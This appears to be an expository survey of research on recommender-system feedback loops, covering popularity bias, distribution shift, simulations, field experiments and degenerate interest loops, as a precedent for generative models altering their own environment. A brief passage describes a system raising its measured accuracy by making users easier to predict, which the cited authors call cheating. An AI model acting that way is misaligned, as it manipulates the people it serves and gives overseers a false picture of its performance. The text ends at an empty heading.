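# Recommender-System Feedback Loops as a Precedent for AI Models That Change Their Own Environment

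## How a recommender changes the data it learns from

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses and ranks items for each user of a service, such as videos on a streaming site, products in an online shop or articles on a news page. Researchers call each showing of an item to a user an exposure. Engineers build a recommender from records of how people reacted to past exposures. An earlier version of the recommender chose those exposures, so its output shapes the data used to build the next version. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's outputs change the data or conditions it later works with. The literature on these loops and the distortions that go with them is large. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) covers over 180 papers on bias in recommenders alone. This research is also relevant to generative models, which write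 text and code on request, because they too add to the surroundings in which they later work.

*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) traces recommender systems to tools that helped people cope with the many articles, songs and videos arriving over email lists. According to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026), early methods looked for similar items or for users with similar histories. Between 2006 and 2010 the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how viewers would rate films, pushed researchers to focus on a score s(u, i) that estimates how user u will respond to item i.

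Matrix factorisation, the method behind many of the winning entries, gives every user a list of numbers p_u and every item a list q_i, typically 20 to 100 numbers long. The score s(u, i) = p_u · q_i is the sum of the products of matching numbers. If the lists had only two numbers, one for sport and one for politics, a reader at (0.9, 0.2) and a match report at (0.8, 0.1) would score 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The same reader and a budget story at (0.1, 0.9) would score 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27, so the match report would rank higher. In practice the numbers carry no labels. A training procedure finds the values that best reproduce recorded behaviour, so any gap or slant in the record passes into the scores. Current recommenders use neural networks and take in information such as the time of day or the device, but many still place users and items in a shared space like this.

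### From catalogue to click

Running the heaviest model on every item for every visitor would take too much computation for a large service. *E2E-GRec* (2025) describes the usual alternative, a pipeline with three stages. Candidate generation cuts a catalogue that may contain billions of items down to a small set. Ranking scores those candidates with a more elaborate model, and re-ranking adjusts the order for aims such as variety, fairness or revenue. The service shows the user the top of the list and logs the reaction, and engineers retrain the model on the log.

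How often companies retrain their recommenders varies a good deal. *DRanker* (Khokher, Nemirovsky and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that orders titles on the Disney+ homepage by predicting whether a viewer will engage with each one and for how long. The team retrains it frequently during the week, on hundreds of millions of examples from several months of viewing. Yandex Music, a streaming service, updates its model much more often. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a single model that both selects candidate songs and ranks them, with new weights (the numbers that training adjusts) going live every 10 minutes. When a listener skips a song, the skip takes a median of 45 minutes to affect the model that picks songs for other listeners.

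### Two rounds on a news page

The cycle is easy to follow in news, because articles go stale quickly and each round starts with a largely fresh pool. *ZoRRO* (Kruse, Tofteskov and colleagues, 2026) ran several rankings at the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet on a pool of the 250 most popular recent articles, updated throughout the trial. Earlier readers' behavior therefore already affected which articles were available to rank.

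In an invented example, a newspaper has 1,000 readers a day and one free slot at the top of its front page. Its recommender scores each topic by its past click rate (clicks divided by exposures). Readers like football and local politics equally and click on either topic 10% of the time they see it. The log holds 100 past exposures of each topic, and by chance football got 12 clicks and politics 8.

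In round one, the recommender estimates a click rate of 12 per cent for football and 8 per cent for politics, so it shows all 1,000 readers a football story. About 100 of them click. The log now contains 1,100 football exposures with 112 clicks, but still only 100 politics exposures with 8 clicks. When the engineers retrain the model, its estimate for football falls to 10.2 per cent, very near the true rate, and its estimate for politics stays at 8 per cent.

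The second round has new articles, but the recommender scores topics, so it shows football again. Its estimate for politics is as wrong as it was on the first day. Even a million more readers will not correct it unless someone deliberately shows politics to test it, because articles that are not shown get no clicks to learn from. The error persists even though the log is accurate and the readers' tastes have not changed.

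By the second morning, though, other things may have changed too. Readers who read about a transfer rumour yesterday may want to know how the transfer ended. The sports editor, citing the 100 clicks, may have put another reporter on the story, so that 40 of the 250 candidate articles are now about football, up from 25.

### Three routes back

In the example, the recommender's choices affect the data it later learns from in three ways: through the record of what it showed, users' interests, and the content producers make. These effects often occur at the same time, but they work differently and call for different remedies.

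A recommender can change its data through what gets recorded, even if no user changes. Chen and colleagues explain that the goal is a low average error over all pairs of users and items, but training minimises the average error over the pairs in the log. The two averages agree in expectation when the log is a fair sample of all the pairs, which it isn't if a recommender helped to fill it. Users also choose what to click, which skews the log further. *EB-NeRD* (2024), a public dataset from Ekstra Bladet, covers 1,103,602 users and 125,541 articles, or roughly 139 billion possible pairs, and about 38 million visits. Even at twenty articles a visit, the log would cover less than 1 per cent of the pairs, though many of the pairs could never have occurred because the articles had expired.

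A missing click is also ambiguous, because the user may have declined the item or never seen it. The Ekstra Bladet log separates the two cases by listing both the articles in view on each visit and those the reader opened. The Disney+ team at first found it impractical to join viewing records with exposure records, so it drew its negative examples at random from the catalogue. Training can therefore treat a title the viewer never came across as one the viewer did not want. Khokher and colleagues found random sampling a strong baseline, and it keeps the old ranking from determining which titles count as declined.

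In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) use the term "machine-learning model feedback loop" for cases where a system's decisions affect which data it later learns from. They find such loops well beyond recommenders. A lender, for instance, learns about repayment only from the people who got a loan. They note that retraining forms no loop if the new data arrive regardless of what the system decided. They also distinguish a related effect, in which the system's description of a person changes but the person does not. For example, many recommenders use viewing time as an input, and viewing time depends on what the recommender offered. Popularity bias, the tendency to recommend already popular items more often than users' interest in them warrants, arises largely because the recommender's choices affect which data are recorded.

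A recommender can change its data by changing people's interests. Pagan and colleagues call this the individual feedback loop. For example, news articles influence a reader's opinion on a political issue, and the changed opinion then affects what the reader clicks. The audience can also change even if no individual reader does, when readers who find nothing for them leave and the log then describes only those who remain. Clicks are a poor guide to which of these happened, because football's share of clicks can rise when the recommender shows more football, when readers become more interested in it, or when the readers who came for politics leave.

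In the producer route, the recommender changes what content gets made. De Pasquale and colleagues describe creators who move towards formats and topics that draw high engagement, for example because they are sensational or emotionally charged. The classification by Pagan and colleagues has no separate category for this, so their five loops do not cover everything that happens with recommenders. Unlike the interest route, the producer route reaches every reader, since the extra football stories are there even for those who never look at the recommended slot. It is probably slower too, because a newsroom takes longer to reassign reporters than a server takes to load new weights. Dean and colleagues point out that common designs treat both viewers' tastes and the available content as fixed, so these designs model neither the interest route nor the producer route.

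### Distribution shift and environment drift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data the model receives later. Suppose x is everything the recommender has on record about a reader, an article and the moment, and y is the outcome, a click or no click. The probability of a given pair is the product of two factors, P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), and either factor can change.

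Covariate shift is a change in P(x), meaning a change in who or what arrives. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory content attracts readers with extreme views and drives moderate ones away. Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), meaning a change in how the same inputs lead to outcomes. In the paper's example, seeing a fake news story makes a reader find it more believable and presumably take more interest in such stories afterwards.

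The three routes do not map neatly onto the two kinds of shift. Producers who write more about football mostly change P(x). The record route causes a covariate shift even if readers and articles stay the same, because the log covers the articles that earlier rankings favoured, while the model has to score all 250 candidates. Changed interests can cause either kind of shift, depending partly on what the engineers chose to measure. If a reader's new taste shows up in the reading history that the model takes as input, x has changed, and the old relation between histories and clicks may still hold. If the model's only inputs are the reader's age and town, the same x now leads to different clicks.

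Environment drift is gradual change in the inputs and surroundings that a deployed system meets, and distribution shift is the gap that drift has produced at any given moment. This section concerns the drift that a recommender's own outputs cause. Krueger and colleagues call shift caused by an algorithm's own behaviour auto-induced distributional shift. They contrast it with shift that would happen anyway, as when snow makes winter roads differ from a crash predictor's summer training data whether or not anyone uses the predictor. Self-caused change is not always harmful, since a good collision alarm prevents crashes that it predicts. Theorists study such cases as performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes the outcomes it tries to predict.

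Changes that a system causes in its own environment are hard to detect because they can improve its scores. If a service judges its recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks, the score rises both when the predictions improve and when users become easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues consider the latter a form of cheating in news recommendation.

### The tests, and the claim about them

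Offline evaluation tests a system on past data without showing its outputs to users. A researcher holds back the last part of an old log, has the recommender rank the articles readers were shown at the time, and checks how high it ranks the ones they clicked.

An A/B test randomly assigns a live system's users to two versions and compares the results. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long A/B test at the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten. The test compared the ordinary ranking with one in which a personalised recommender influenced 20 per cent of the score.

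The comparison extends to generative models because their output can remain available after the user has read it. Someone asks a model for an explanation or a program and publishes the reply on a website or in a shared code library. When another person later asks about the page or wants a bug in the program fixed, the model that replies may retrieve the earlier text or may have trained on it. Dean and colleagues already cite the mass production of search spam (pages written to rank high in search engines) as an effect of text generators. Whether the recommender is a good precedent depends on how far a published answer, like an item shown by a recommender, changes the data and questions the system receives next.

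The precedent is meant to support the general claim that tests before release cannot cover situations the release itself creates. Dean and colleagues come close to this claim when they argue that training on a large static dataset leaves out how a system changes its environment, so deployment can cause an unforeseen shift. The claim is plainly true of offline evaluation at the imaginary newspaper, since no old log contains the stories the sports editor will commission because of the new ranking. An A/B test is a small release, so it catches some of the release's effects, but its groups usually share one supply of content. In the Ekstra Bladet trial, 45 per cent of users got one ranking, 45 per cent another and 10 per cent a list of the most popular articles, all from the same pool. If one ranking had led editors to commission more sport, the extra sport would have gone to all three groups,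 so comparing them would not have shown that effect.

Dean and colleagues make a weaker claim than "cannot." They argue that current design and evaluation fail to account for how systems and users shape one another, and they propose mathematical models and simulators to anticipate these effects. A simulator could include the sports editor if its builders had some idea of how editors respond to click counts. But Dean and colleagues say that most recommender simulators leave out creators' decisions entirely.

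## Popularity bias from logs of what was shown

The imaginary newspaper kept its wrong estimate for politics because no reader saw another politics story. Recommenders keep wrong estimates for single items in the same way, and in a catalogue of thousands this concentrates recommendations on a few items.

Suppose items A and B each have a true click rate of 10 per cent. A recommender shows each item 20 times, and A gets 3 clicks while B gets 1, so the estimated rates are 15 per cent for A and 5 per cent for B. Chance alone gives two such items different numbers of clicks after 20 showings each almost four times in five.

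If the recommender now always shows the item with the higher estimate, it shows A. After another 1,000 showings, A will have about 103 clicks from 1,020 exposures, so its estimate will be near 10 per cent, which is correct. B will still have 1 click from 20 exposures, so its estimate will stay at 5 per cent. The recommender shows B again only if A's estimate falls below 5 per cent, for example if A's first 41 new showings get no clicks. The chance that A's estimate ever falls that far is about 3 per cent. Otherwise the recommender keeps showing A and collects no more data that could correct B's estimate.

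The rule thus corrects estimates that are too high but not those that are too low. In the example, the error doesn't make users worse off, because A is as good as B. But if B's true rate were 20 per cent, it would still get one click or none in its 20 showings about 7 per cent of the time, and the recommender would keep showing A, the worse item. Anyone who later compares the click counts, 103 against 1, will think that A is far more popular.

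Popular items have a further advantage under collaborative filtering, a family of methods, including matrix factorisation, that recommend to one user what similar users have chosen. These methods have little data on items that few people have chosen. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, used theoretical models and simulations to show that this can make popular products more popular and unpopular ones less so.

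Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, worked out how the bias grows from one round of training to the next. Suppose a log holds D interactions with items whose average popularity is P, and the recommender suggests items whose average popularity is higher by θ. If users accept K suggestions, the log's new average is P + Kθ/(D + K). With a log of 1 million ratings, 10,000 accepted suggestions, and suggested films that have 500 more ratings than the log's average, the average rises by about 5 ratings in one round. The next round starts from the higher average, so its suggestions are more popular still. Mansoury and colleagues assume that θ is positive in every round, so their formula describes how an existing bias grows but not how it starts. Chance differences like the one between A and B may be one cause.

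### Simulations of repeated retraining

Few researchers can run a live service for years under several different recommenders, so most of the evidence on long-term feedback loops comes from simulations. In these, programmed users choose from lists and a recommender retrains on their choices.

Mansoury and colleagues ran such a loop for 20 rounds on a public log from the film site MovieLens, which holds 1,000,209 ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users. In each round they trained a recommender and gave every user a list. The user then accepted a film, with films higher on the list more likely to be accepted. The program generated a rating from the user's and the film's past averages plus some noise, and added it to the log for the next round of training. They tested a ranking of the most popular films, a method that looks for users with similar ratings, and Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR),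 a kind of matrix factorisation that learns to score the films a user has chosen above the rest.

With all three algorithms, the average popularity of the recommended films rose from round to round, and a smaller share of the catalogue appeared on anyone's list. The effect was strongest for BPR, which started with a fairly wide selection. The paper does not settle why, but one possible reason is that BPR treats every film a user has not chosen as less attractive than the ones they chose, including films the user never came across.

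Mansoury and colleagues tracked the mix of genres in each user's profile and found that the loop moved women's profiles significantly further from their starting point than men's. Women made up 1,709 of the 6,040 users and gave about a quarter of the ratings. Their profiles moved towards the mix that the whole population had at the start, which mostly reflected men's ratings. Mansoury and colleagues point out that the system's record of people's tastes changed, not the tastes themselves. In the simulation, the chance that a user accepts a film depends only on its rank, so a user who dislikes war films accepts one in first place as readily as any other film. The simulation can therefore help estimate how far a record drifts when people take whatever ranks highest, but it is a poor guide to how often real people do that.

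Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users. Each item had a fixed utility between 0 and 1 for each user, and users knew on average 98 per cent of an item's utility before they chose. Ten new items arrived at each step, and each user picked one item they had not consumed before. The choice depended on the known utility multiplied by a discount for rank, n^(−0.8) for the item in nth place, so an item in tenth place needed more than six times the known utility of the item in first place to be chosen over it.

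Chaney and colleagues compared four common recommenders with a random order and with an ideal ranking by true utility. One recommender ranked items by popularity, one by item attributes, one by the choices of a user's friends and one by matrix factorisation. They measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number either had consumed, and compared the result with the same figure under ideal recommendations.

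When the researchers trained the recommenders only once, halfway through a run of 100 steps, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal ranking and then drifted back. When they retrained at every step after the tenth, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal ranking did. This excess similarity grew with each cycle and brought no matching gain in utility. Among users paired at random, the popularity ranking increased similarity most and the attribute-based one least. Retraining therefore did the lasting damage in this model. The amount is hard to judge because the paper gives these results as curves without percentages.

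Users who got less utility relative to the ideal ranking tended to be more like their nearest neighbours. Chaney and colleagues take this as a sign that homogenisation can push some people into worse choices. Alternatively, the models may represent unusual tastes badly, which would give the same people both poor recommendations and items suited to others. In a preliminary trial, weighting the logged choices to correct for the recommender's influence raised utility and reduced homogenisation.

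In this simulation, matrix factorisation and attribute-based ranking made users about equally similar to one another, but matrix factorisation distributed consumption more unequally across items. The similarity of users therefore doesn't determine how concentrated consumption is. No recommender could change how many different items a person consumed, because every user picked one new item at each step.

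### More variety for each user, less for all

A recommender can increase the variety of items each person consumes while reducing the variety consumed across all users. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with four users who each consume a different one of four items, A, B, C and D. A recommender then leads all four to consume both A and B. Each user now consumes two items instead of one, but no one consumes C or D.

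Researchers usually measure such concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items sell equally and close to 1 when a few items account for nearly all sales. In the example, it rises from 0 to 0.5. Fleder and Hosanagar remark that a fall in overall diversity surprises people who credit recommendations with showing them new products. This may be because a user of such a service would notice only the new discoveries.

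Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, tested the pattern on purchase histories volunteered by Amazon customers. They kept 2,191 customers who bought something every month and treated 1,561 product categories as the items. Starting from six months of real data, they simulated 24 months of purchases and retrained the recommender each month. For each purchase, the simulated customer had a fixed probability, the adoption rate, of picking from the recommender's list of 20. Otherwise the customer chose from a personal set of 40 per cent generally popular categories, 40 per cent categories the customer had often bought, and 20 per cent unfamiliar ones.

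Barlacchi and colleagues ran seven recommenders at adoption rates from 0 to 1. As adoption rose, the average Gini coefficient of individual customers fell by 11 to 35 per cent, which they interpreted as more varied purchasing, though the coefficient barely changed for light buyers. Collective diversity also fell for most recommenders, by up to 28 per cent.

The largest fall came from LightGCN, a model that learns from the network of customers and the things they bought. At full adoption it recommended only the 20 most popular categories, and since each list had 20 places, everyone got the same ones. Purchases in all other categories stayed at their starting level, and the average similarity between customers rose by 110 per cent. With NeuMF, a neural-network extension of matrix factorisation and the most accurate of the seven models, similarity fell by 33 per cent and collective diversity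 ended roughly where it began.

Barlacchi and colleagues computed each customer's Gini coefficient only over the categories that customer had bought, so the individual figures measure how evenly customers spread their purchases over those categories, not how many categories they bought. A customer who buys only coffee scores 0, the same as one who buys fifty different things once each.

A few months later, the same group ran eight recommenders in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), again with 24 monthly retrainings. They used a smaller selection of the Amazon data (1,021 customers and 1,448 items) and listening records from the music site Last.fm (366 listeners and 9,254 artists). On the Amazon data, concentration mostly rose with adoption. It rose most steeply with SpectralCF, another network-based model, whose collective Gini coefficient went from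 0.71 when nobody followed its recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. On Last.fm, the changes were small.

The three models that concentrated Amazon purchases most sharply had recommended only 1.7, 4.1 and 7.5 per cent of the catalogue in the initial accuracy test, before the loop started. The other five had recommended between 39 and 71 per cent. This is only one dataset, but it suggests that counting how many different items a model recommends on old data can give some warning of what retraining will do.

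The main finding of the 2026 paper is that, at a constant adoption rate, individual diversity fell steadily over the 24 months, with every recommender and on both datasets. At the end of that period, individual diversity looked higher where people followed the recommender more, clearly so on Last.fm. The paper calls this apparent gain illusory. Greater adoption gave people a more varied start, but that variety then declined.

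That is probably too strong, because the reported decline occurs at every adoption rate tested, including zero, where no simulated user takes a recommendation. The simulated users' own habits could produce such a decline, since 40 per cent of the items they consider are ones they have already consumed often. Measuring the recommender's effect requires comparing users who follow it with users who do not at the same moment, and on Last.fm that comparison still favoured the recommender after two years. The simulation therefore supports the claim that an early gain in variety does not last, but it gives less reason to blame the loop for the loss.

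### Two field experiments

Field experiments use real users instead of programmed ones. Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed a two-week trial in August 2013 on the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers. The trial covered 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. One group saw a panel headed "People who viewed this item also viewed", a second group saw a panel based on purchases, and a control group of 876,301 users saw no panel.

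Both panels made overall views and purchases more concentrated than in the control group (p < 0.001), and the panel based on purchases had the larger effect. The effect was modest. The Gini coefficients for purchases are plotted on a scale from 0.76 to 0.82, so they rose by at most 0.06. Niche products sold more than they did without recommendations, but popular products gained more, so niche products lost market share.

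Individual shoppers' purchases did not become narrower. Their average Gini coefficient fell very slightly, if at all, but the measure could hardly have registered a change. Lee and Hosanagar computed it over all 963 of the retailer's subcategories at the level they used, so a shopper who buys from one subcategory scores 0.999 and one who buys from two scores 0.998. The records of which products people bought together are more informative. Recommendations led shoppers into new kinds of products, but similar shoppers went to the same ones. This is the same correlated exploration as in the four-user example, at the scale of a large shop.

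The experiment by Holtz and colleagues suggests the opposite. For two weeks in spring 2019, Spotify showed a shelf of ten podcasts to 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast there. The control group saw the podcasts most popular among people of the same age group, gender and country. The treatment group saw podcasts that a neural network chose for each person based on their music listening and demographic details.

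Personal recommendations raised the number of podcast streams per user by 28.9 per cent. Holtz and colleagues measured the variety of each person's listening by its entropy, which is 0 if all of it falls into one category, such as comedy or news, and grows as it spreads over more. Among people who played at least one podcast, entropy was 11.5 per cent lower in the group given personal recommendations. These people were not a random selection, because the recommendations drew in new listeners. But the researchers also estimated the effect on people who would have listened with or without personal recommendations, and found a fall there too. Listeners also became less like one another, as the distance between each person's mix of categories and the average mix grew by 6 per cent, from 0.710 to 0.753.

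### Where simulations and experiments part

The two experiments used different baselines. The retailer compared its recommender with no recommendations, so that trial measured the effect of adding one. Spotify compared personalised recommendations with a list of popular podcasts, which is itself a recommender and gives the same ten titles to everyone in a demographic group. Almost any personalised selection would make listeners less alike than that. The Spotify result fits the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, in which the popularity ranking also made randomly paired users more alike than the personalised methods did.

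The experiments also went through far fewer cycles than the simulations, which ran 20 to 90 rounds. The retailer's system recomputed its recommendations every three days, and Spotify's lists stayed the same throughout. The loop at the retailer was also weak because the system learned from the behaviour of the whole site, and 77 per cent of the users in the trial saw no panel. If everyone had seen one, each retraining would have drawn on more clicks that the recommender had prompted. The trial may therefore understate the concentration that a full launch would cause over a year, but its results can't be used to estimate by how much.

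The simulations rely on assumptions about users that the experiments don't need. A simulated customer may follow the recommender for every purchase, which is far more often than real shoppers do. The Gini coefficient of 0.95 for SpectralCF comes from that extreme case. The simulations also don't allow recommendations to create demand. Chaney and colleagues gave each user one item per step, and Barlacchi and colleagues copied the number of purchases from the real data. Because the total is fixed, an item that loses market share must also lose sales.

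In the field, total consumption grew. Purchases per visitor at the retailer were about 5 per cent higher with either panel than without, so niche products could sell more even as their share fell. Most of the extra podcast streams came from people who would otherwise have played none. For a small producer, whether a recommender increases total consumption matters more than how it changes the Gini coefficient.

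The two kinds of evidence broadly agree on concentration, which rose in the retailer's trial and with most of the simulated recommenders, though the choice of algorithm can cancel the effect. They disagree about individual variety, which rose with adoption in the 2025 simulation, hardly changed at the retailer and fell on Spotify. Holtz and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Lee and Hosanagar to different algorithms, settings and measures. The measures alone could explain much of the difference in results. Someone who listens only to comedy has an entropy of 0, the narrowest possible result, but also scores 0 on the Gini coefficient that Barlacchi and colleagues used, where 0 is the most varied possible result. Until someone applies one measure to both kinds of evidence, it would be unwise to say that recommenders in general make individual consumption more or less varied.

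### Separating the recommender's influence from taste

Holtz and colleagues, like Lee and Hosanagar, knew which users had seen which kind of recommendation. A researcher who has only a table of ratings can't tell whether a high rating reflects the user's taste or the recommender's suggestion. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to separate the two using a single snapshot of the ratings, with no record of what the service had shown or when.

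"Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems" treats observed ratings as the sum of true ratings and the recommender's contribution, and acknowledges that no one can separate the two without strong assumptions. The paper assumes that the recommender uses similarities between items, that users accept its suggestions with a constant probability α, that its effects are weak enough to shrink from round to round, and that it leaves each user's average rating roughly unchanged.

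The observed table is then the true table plus a series of ever fainter echoes of it. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks a table into separate patterns, each with a strength σ. Under these assumptions the loop leaves the patterns alone and only inflates their strengths:

σ_observed = σ_true / (1 − α σ_true²)

Solving this for σ_true removes the recommender's contribution. With α = 1, an observed strength of 2 shrinks to 0.78, while one of 0.2 shrinks to 0.19. The correction is therefore largest for the strongest patterns, which a loop would have amplified most.

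Sinha and colleagues then estimated what share of the ratings in several public datasets a recommender had affected. The estimates were 0.04 and 0.05 for two sets of joke ratings from Jester, a site without a recommender, 0.27 for Netflix ratings, and 0.28, 0.30 and 0.38 for three successively larger MovieLens sets. This is the order one would hope for. But beer and wine reviews scored between 0.15 and 0.22, against 0.12 for reviews of fine foods, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that reviewers may respond to common features such as a wine's age or a beer's strength. If so, the method partly counts shared taste as the recommender's influence.

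The method also works only on ratings that exist. It can adjust the weight of A's many clicks, but it cannot supply the data that more showings of B would have produced. Collecting that data requires exploration, which means deliberately showing items other than the current best guess.

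## Changes in user interests and the evidence on filter bubbles

Exploration corrects a recommender's estimate of a user's taste if that taste stays the same. But if seeing an item changes how much a person likes it, further recommendations may change the taste as well as measure it. People worry most about degenerate feedback loops, which drive a user's interests ever further from where they started. Theorists have worked out conditions under which these loops occur. Experiments on real users have mostly found small effects, but it is debatable how reassuring these results are.

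### A model in which interest feeds on itself

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models one user who interacts repeatedly with the same recommender. The user's interest in item a at step t is a number, μ_t(a), which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. At each step the recommender shows a few items and the user clicks on some of them. In the simplest version, interest in a clicked item rises by a small amount δ, and interest in an item shown but not clicked falls by δ. Interest in all other items does not change.

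In the simulations, a user with interest μ in an item clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), which is 50 per cent at an interest of 0, 73 per cent at 1 and 27 per cent at −1. With δ = 0.01, an interest of 1 rises by 0.01 on 73 per cent of showings and falls by 0.01 on the rest, an average gain of 0.0046 per showing. An interest of −1 falls by 0.0046 on average. As interest moves further from zero, the user's reactions become more one-sided and interest changes faster. These interests would therefore tend to move further from zero even if the recommender showed both items equally often.

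Jiang and colleagues measure how far the user has moved by the distance ‖μ_t − μ_0‖: square the change in interest for each item, add up the squares and take the root. They then define two kinds of degeneracy, both of which must hold with probability 1:

- Interest is weakly degenerate if lim sup ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞. The distance eventually exceeds any limit one cares to name, but it may shrink again in between.
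- Interest is strongly degenerate if lim ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞. For any limit, there is a time after which the distance never falls below it again.

They also separate two ideas that popular accounts tend to merge. They use "echo chamber" for the effect of repeated exposure on the user's own interest, and "filter bubble" only for the system's selection of limited content for the user. To study the echo chamber alone, they imagine a recommender that always shows the same item. It makes no selection, so any change in interest comes from the user's reactions.

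Their first theorem gives very mild conditions for weak degeneracy. There must be some level of interest at or above which each showing can raise interest, and at or below which each showing can lower it. A technical condition rules out changes that shrink to nothing. The proof uses the fact that, within any bounded range, there is a fixed chance, however small, that enough consecutive changes in the same direction will carry interest out of the range. Over infinitely many showings, such a run is certain to occur. The theorem therefore covers even a user whose interest usually returns to the middle, though leaving the range could take longer than the user's lifetime.

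The second theorem, on strong degeneracy, requires more assumptions. No single showing may change interest by more than a fixed amount. Above some high level of interest, the average change per showing must be upward by at least some ε > 0, and below some low level it must be downward by at least ε. Interest then goes to plus or minus infinity and does not return. The important assumption is that someone with a strong interest becomes, on average, more interested with every further showing.

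A version without randomness shows how much depends on this. Suppose that each showing changes interest by kμ + b, so that μ_{t+1} = (1 + k)μ_t + b. For k ≠ 0, the solution is

μ_t = (μ_0 + b/k)(1 + k)^t − b/k

Interest stays constant if it starts at exactly −b/k. With k = 0.1 and b = −0.1, this resting point is 1. A user who starts at 1.2 reaches 1.5 after 10 showings and 24.5 after 50. A user who starts at 0.8 reaches 0.5 after 10 showings and −22.5 after 50, so two people with almost the same taste end up at opposite extremes. With k = −0.1 and b = 0.1, the resting point is again 1, but both users move toward it, reaching 1.07 and 0.93 after 10 showings.

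Interest stabilizes when k is between −2 and 0. It grows exponentially when k is positive, and when k is below −2 it overshoots the resting point by more each time, which is weak degeneracy. Whether a recommender can drive a person to an extreme depends on whether strong interest reinforces itself or wears off with repetition, as when a listener tires of a song. The mathematics can't show which is true of real users.

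### Accuracy, exploration and the supply of new items

Jiang and colleagues then reintroduced selection by simulating a recommender that chose from a pool of 100 items. They drew starting interests at random between −1 and 1 and each item's step δ between −0.01 and 0.01. The recommender showed 5 items at each of 5,000 time steps. Jiang and colleagues averaged the results over 30 runs.

A negative δ reverses the rule, so a click lowers interest. About half the items have a negative δ, and interest in them tends to drift back towards zero. Jiang and colleagues write that, by their second theorem, interest in every item goes to infinity, but this can only be right for items with a positive δ, because the others don't meet the theorem's condition on the average change. The error probably matters little for the comparison, since most of the recommenders soon concentrated on the items in which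 interest grew.

They compared five algorithms. One picked items at random. The Oracle had the user's exact current interests and showed the five items that ranked highest. The Optimal Oracle had each item's δ and showed the five items with the largest values. The other two learned from clicks. The upper confidence bound method (UCB) adds a bonus to the scores of items it has rarely shown, and Thompson sampling draws a plausible click rate for each item from the evidence so far and shows the items with the highest draws. The Optimal Oracle moved the user's interests fastest by a wide margin, followed by the Oracle, Thompson sampling and UCB. Random selection also moved them, but the most slowly.

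The Oracle did more damage than the learning methods because it was more accurate. It showed the items the user was most likely to click, the clicks raised interest in them, and they stayed at the top. Jiang and colleagues base their general argument on what they call the surfacing assumption, that the items in which interest grows fastest eventually have the highest interest. If this holds, a recommender that ranks perfectly by current interest eventually picks exactly those items. A less accurate one sometimes shows items in which interest grows slowly or not at all, which slows the process.

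Exploration can speed up degeneration. The noiseless Oracle largely kept to the five items that started highest, and interest in some of those grew slowly. With random noise added to its scores, it sometimes showed an item with a larger δ, which then overtook the others and stayed in the list. In runs of 20,000 steps, a little noise therefore led to faster degeneration than none. More noise slowed it again, because showings were spread over more items. Exploration would have helped item B recover from its unlucky start, but it can also find the items a person is most easily drawn into.

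Their most promising remedy is to keep adding items to the pool. A user's interest in an item changes only when they see it, so showing each item less often limits how far that interest can move. Over 10,000 steps, a recommender that shows 5 items at a time makes 50,000 showings, or an average of 500 per item with a fixed pool of 100. If the pool grows with the square root of time, it reaches 600 items and the average falls to 83. If 5 new items arrive at every step, the pool reaches 50,100 items and each needs to appear only about once. In the simulation, random selection and UCB stopped degenerating at square-root growth, and Thompson sampling stopped once the pool grew in proportion to time. Both oracles degenerated at every growth rate. The Oracle kept showing the same few items, in which the user's interest was already high, and the Optimal Oracle picked out any new item whose δ was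 among the five largest.

This remedy depends on the model's assumption that items are independent, so that interest in one doesn't affect interest in another. Jiang and colleagues allow an "item" to be a whole category. If a newspaper reader is interested in football rather than in a particular match report, new match reports offer no protection. The number of topics grows far more slowly than the number of articles.

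Jiang and colleagues model interest as unbounded. Real interest is surely bounded, but they show that their results also hold on a bounded scale, where degeneracy means approaching the end of the scale. In practice, the speed of change matters more than the limit, because an interest of 5 already means a click on 99 per cent of showings, and a rise from 5 to 50 would have almost no observable effect. With the largest step in the simulation, interest in an item would take about 500 showings to rise from 1 to 5. The simulation cannot show whether that corresponds to a month or a decade of real use, because the researchers chose the step size and did not estimate it from people. The model also has only one user, so friends cannot influence one another. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes interests directly.

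Researchers at Facebook reached a similar prediction with a different model in 2021, and they did have a live service on which to test part of it. Their recommender used matrix factorisation and chose items at random, giving higher-scoring items a better chance. They assumed that users drift slightly towards recommendations that match their tastes and away from others. Even with a slight drift and no intervention, the user's preferences never settled at a fixed point, an effect the researchers called preference amplification. The effect was stronger when the selection was less random. If a user began with some affinity for a rare kind of problematic content, the system became more likely to recommend it over time.

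The live test, on a large video recommender, lowered the ranking of videos with borderline nudity for users who consistently saw a lot of them. Exposure to such videos fell and overall engagement rose by 2 per cent. The rise fits better with the system having overestimated these users' interest from some early clicks than with their tastes having changed. The published summary gives neither the number of users nor the length of the test, so the result is weak evidence.

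### Learners that gain by changing their users

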